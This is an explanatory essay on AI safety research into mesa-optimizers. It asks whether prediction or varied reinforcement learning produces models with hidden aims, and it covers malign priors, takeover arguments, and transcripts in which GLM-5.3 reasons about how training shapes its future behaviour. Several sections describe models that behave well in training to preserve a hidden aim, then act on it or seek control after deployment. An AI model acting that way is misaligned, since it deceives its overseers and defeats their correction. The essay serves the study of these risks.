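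Compression also matters, because training methods tend to favour simple solutions and a search can be a short way to encode complicated behaviour. A general program for finding paths takes less space than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a training process that strongly favours short programs might produce the path-finder even if training only ever uses one maze. For the coin, compression favours a network that doesn't search, because a set of candidates and a scoring formula take more space to store than an instruction to add one and divide by twelve.

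A penalty on running time makes a network less likely to learn to search, because it favors working out useful rules during training. Gradient descent also makes search harder to learn, because it improves a network in small steps and can reach a search only if partly built versions already improve the score. Memory makes search more likely, since a network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete one.

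One of the 2019 considerations applies especially to language models. Predicting what people do may require something like a simulation of human judgment, including people's motives for choosing one action over another. A network that can reason about people's optimization could reuse the same machinery for its own. This argument depends on what the network has to predict, because a coin predictor can be as close to Bayes-optimal as a language model without modelling any people.

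Hubinger and colleagues offered these points as hypotheses. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their transformers a new matrix in every sequence, and the transformers seem to fit it partly by gradient descent. This is some support for the idea that varied tasks favour optimization at run time.

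### What varied reinforcement learning favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to measure what training favours. Its mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

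The post *Physics of RL* uses a simpler model to show how this could happen. In each training task, the AI can either reason about what will earn reward or use a skill specific to the task. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and each approach improves with practice. With only one task, reward-seeking wins if it starts out better and the specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if reward-seeking improves much faster.

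With more tasks, improvements in reward-seeking on one task can carry over to others. If they carry over at least as well as improvements in task-specific skills do, and reward-seeking has an advantage on average, then with enough variety reward-seeking wins even if it was very rare at first. The number of tasks needed grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

This resembles the 2019 argument, in which training had to divide its effort among N situations but could use a general search in all of them. However, a strategy can be general without being a search for reward. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well between tasks too. The post's model also assumes that getting better at a task in one way never helps with the other way, which the post describes as unrealistic. The post presents the effect of variety as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

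Neither the framework nor the simpler model relies on Bayes-optimality. As *Physics of RL* notes, a model could in principle earn high reward in every training environment by memorizing a table of good actions, without representing reward. The framework and the simpler model both concern reinforcement learning, so they give no direct reason to expect reward-seeking in a network that has only learned to predict.

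### Choosing what to compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an argument about prediction in 2008, and Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* restates it for systems that learn to imitate people by predicting what they would do. According to the argument, very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, and the part of the predictor that makes the decisions will recognize this and try to take control.

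Yudkowsky's argument depends on limited computing power, since a predictor with unlimited computing power wouldn't have to choose what to think about. The complete class theorem is irrelevant to this argument because it doesn't account for the computation a forecast requires. Under the theorem, two rules with the same outputs are equivalent, even if one takes a second to run and the other takes a century.

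The step from choices to a goal still has a gap like the one in the argument from admissibility. An induction head improves accuracy by attending to earlier occurrences of the current state, but it uses a formula fixed by training and doesn't work out how other choices would affect the forecast. Some predictions may be too hard for such fixed rules and require a predictor that compares lines of thought. Whether training produces one then depends on the task and the training method, as in the 2019 arguments.

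Cohen and Hutter accept for the sake of argument that the predictor contains a goal-directed part, which they call the subagent. They note that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, for which power over the world is less useful. Their main objection is about what the subagent would believe. To choose between actions, it needs a model of their consequences, and two are available:

- In Model N, its actions affect only the computation that produces the prediction.
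- In Model M, its actions control a computer on Earth and can affect the outside world through it.

Both models fit everything the subagent has observed. Engineers build computers so that a running program has no noticeable effect on its surroundings before it produces an output, and the subagent doesn't care what happens afterwards. Cohen and Hutter argue that Model N is much simpler. If so, a subagent that prefers simple explanations would never learn that it could influence the world, and so would never try.

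One reply is that Model M should require nothing extra, because a subagent that predicts people already needs a detailed model of Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a model covers only the actions the subagent actually takes. To compare options, the subagent must also work out what would happen if the computer did something else. Unlike Model N, Model M therefore needs rules for inserting each possible action into the model of Earth.

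The strength of this answer depends on the size of the addition. If Model M took 30 more bits to describe than Model N, a prior that halves the weight for each bit would make Model M about a billion times less probable. If the loss on one prediction can't exceed 1, the subagent would give up almost no accuracy under Model N for a benefit that exists only under Model M. But if two actions were exactly equally good under Model N, the subagent would choose the one that is better under Model M, even with only a billionth of the weight on that model.

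Nobody knows the actual number of bits. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, abramdemski is sceptical of similar appeals to simplicity, and argues that we know of no way to prove that a mesa-optimizer is more complex than a harmless predictor. Some people expect it to be, because it needs goals and a planner as well as a model of the world. But a predictor of human text already has to describe agents with goals, so a mesa-optimizer might be able to reuse that description with little added complexity. This argument is about the programs that training selects, while Cohen and Hutter compare models inside a subagent. Still, it also makes it hard to be confident that Model M would be much more complex for a predictor of people.

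The claim that both models fit past observations also applies only to some systems. It is reasonable for a network that only outputs predictions, but a model that runs code or searches the web while working on an answer can receive input showing that its intermediate choices affect things outside its own computation, which is evidence for something like Model M. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation learners and say that other types of AI are cause for worry.

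### Hypotheses that contain agents

Solomonoff induction is a theory of prediction in which an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its data. Its universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, typically halving the weight for each extra bit. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that some programs that fit the data might simulate intelligent beings with their own aims.

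As Cohen and Hutter recount the argument, these beings suspect that someone is using programs like theirs to make predictions. They produce data that happens to match what the predictor has seen, so the predictor gives their program significant weight. Then they insert well-timed errors that serve their interests in the predictor's world, for example by causing people to build an AI that works for the beings. Christiano considers it possible, but not likely, that the argument applies to the advanced AI systems people eventually build.

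In Christiano's argument, the dangerous aim belongs to an agent that one of the predictor's hypotheses describes, so the danger comes from the prior, not from the predictor's loss. The argument requires a predictor that uses a particular kind of prior, or something close to it, and admissibility gives no reason to expect such a prior.

We also can't tell from a recovered prior whether it includes agents. "A coin with bias 0.7" and "an agent who randomly chooses heads 70% of the time" give every record the same probability. The two hypotheses therefore affect the forecasts in the same way until the agent does something else.

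Good inference doesn't remove the danger either. Suppose a harmless and accurate hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,024. By the same reasoning as in Ryabko's proof, a Bayesian predictor's total log loss is at most 10 bits higher than this hypothesis's, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that is an average of at most 0.00001 bits each. But the bound still allows three predictions where the harmless hypothesis is certain of the right outcome and the predictor gives that outcome a probability of only 1/8. Agents inside other hypotheses could choose when those three errors happen. abramdemski makes the general point that a prior can be nearly ideal for prediction and still be unsafe for making decisions, because an adversary may choose its rare errors.

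Evan Hubinger used the argument to question prediction as a training objective. He calls a loss "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally under it is aligned with our goals. According to Hubinger, optimal prediction requires something like Bayesian inference with the universal prior. If that prior gives influence to hostile agents, a perfectly trained predictor could still be dangerous.

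Lukas, who wrote *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, replied that such a predictor would not be optimal. There are many universal priors, and some predict better than others. If optimal performance means the lowest possible loss on everything the model ever encounters, an agent that inserts an error makes the model worse than optimal. A model that answers every science question correctly cannot manipulate people through its choice of answers. Lukas makes an exception for predictions that affect the outcome.

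Hubinger had also classed a proposal that relies on imitating humans as probably outer aligned. But imitating a person involves predicting what they would do, so an objection to all prediction would also apply to imitation. Lukas concludes that malign priors are an inner alignment problem, meaning that training fails to produce the model the loss was supposed to select. Agents in a hypothesis could predict well on the training and test data and sacrifice accuracy only after deployment.

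The disagreement depends partly on what counts as optimal prediction. A language model's training text covers only a tiny part of the prompts it could be given, so we need some other standard for the rest. One option is to update a universal prior on the training text. Lukas accepts that optimal prediction would then be malign, but rejects this standard because almost nothing would count as outer aligned. Lukas prefers to score the model on other text from alternative histories that would have produced the same training text, but is wary of how contrived this definition is.

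Cohen and Hutter question whether hypotheses with agents would get much weight. The agents can't see the predictor's data, so they have to pick a world at random from those that are important and exploitable, and hope that its data matches. A program can pick from the same worlds directly, without simulating any agents. Either way, the program must specify which world the data comes from and where in that world someone recorded it, so including agents gives no advantage there. If leaving them out saves 20 bits, the direct hypothesis gets about a million times as much weight. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with agents were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own observations.

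This is a good reason to give Christiano's scenario little weight, but it compares only two kinds of hypothesis. abramdemski notes that if we trust a preference for short programs, we should expect the truth to be among the shortest programs that fit the data, but not necessarily the shortest one. Some of the other short programs that fit could still be harmful.

### A hidden aim that predicts perfectly

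Cohen and Hutter's basic argument is that a system that predicts humans well enough to imitate them should be safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans in that position would accept human extinction. A system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate humans well. The argument is convincing for situations where we know the imitation is good, but training provides evidence only about the situations it covers.

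Suppose two networks give Laplace's forecast for every record of ten flips. One computes (h+1)/(n+2) for any record of n flips with h heads. The other represents an aim of its own, which it can best serve by reporting 0.5 whenever a record has twenty flips. The two networks implement the same decision rule on the ten-flip records used in training, so any prior and loss that make one Bayes-optimal also make the other Bayes-optimal. The complete class theorem therefore can't establish whether a network has a mesa-objective.

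The theorem couldn't rule out the hidden aim even with the longer records. After fifteen heads in twenty flips, the first network forecasts 0.727 and the second forecasts 0.5. But always forecasting 0.5 is also admissible, so the network with the hidden aim is admissible at both record lengths if we judge each length separately.

If one argument for mesa-optimizers fails, that gives little assurance that a model is safe. abramdemski worries that researchers put too much effort into blocking the illustrative arguments from 2019. One person, for example, thought mesa-optimizers could arise in networks trained to pursue reward, but not in networks trained only to predict, such as GPT. abramdemski replied that we have little idea when mesa-optimizers arise.

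abramdemski's own statement of the problem is much more general. A rich space of programs contains some harmful mesa-optimizers. A powerful search of that space selects programs that score very well, and some of the harmful ones do. There is therefore some chance that training selects a harmful one. This argument doesn't say how large the chance is, but a case for safety has to show that it is small. The failure of the argument from admissibility leaves that work undone.

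Favouring fast programs may not be enough to rule out mesa-optimizers. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer, but abramdemski reports that Hubinger and another researcher have since proposed counterexamples. Limiting computing time per output may not help either. For example, an AI that controls traffic has to run for years, so it could spread a harmful computation over many outputs.

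Michael Cohen proposed another approach, which doesn't require identifying a mesa-objective. The system keeps a list of good hypotheses, such as the best hundred, and outputs a prediction only when they all make the same one. Otherwise it requests feedback. As long as at least one hypothesis on the list is harmless and always correct, no harmful hypothesis can control the output, though one can block it by predicting something different. The two coin networks would make the same prediction for every ten-flip record, but their predictions would differ for fifteen heads in twenty flips, so the system would request feedback.

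Some researchers think that "mesa-objective" is the wrong concept for real systems. One of them, in a discussion with colleagues, doubted that actual networks contain a simple utility function that they maximize, or a particular neuron that represents their goal. This researcher accepted the term if it just means whatever the system is trying to do, but a mesa-objective in the usual sense has to apply to every possible input. The researcher proposed asking instead whether, on inputs that are reasonably likely to occur, a model tries to do what people want.

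This would be easier to check, and it fits the evidence that many trained networks use a mixture of mechanisms. Hidden aims could still be harmful, because a model that behaves well in tests might behave badly on a likely input after deployment. "Trying to do what people want" also refers to the model's intentions, which are hard to determine from its outputs.

abramdemski agrees that the 2019 definition is too vague for proofs, because nobody has said exactly what counts as an internal search. One substitute is generalization accuracy, which measures how well a model performs on new cases. A strong enough guarantee of accuracy after deployment would exclude a harmful change in behaviour whatever happens inside the network. A low average error rate would not be strong enough, since a single error could come at a crucial moment, so abramdemski suggests giving more weight to errors that matter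 more.

### Reading models' reasoning

Most current evidence about the aims of large models comes from experiments on their behaviour and from the reasoning they write before they act. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard tests in which the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons that training may reinforce what it does now, and takes this into account when it decides how to act. In some cases it considers what kind of agent it wants to be in future situations. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers weren't trying to produce this reasoning.

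A model with a hidden aim could use such reasoning to behave well whenever it thought it was in training, so that training would leave the aim unchanged, and then pursue it after deployment. GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers intended, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Their best guess is that the habit developed from elaborate reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning.

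These transcripts are more direct evidence that the model represents a goal than a low training loss is, because in them the model mentions goals and compares how different actions would affect them. The evidence is still limited, because the model writes this way only occasionally and its written reasoning may not match the computation that determines its action.

Results from one model may not apply to another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3. This was a project for a training course, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more sensitive to what its grader will reward.
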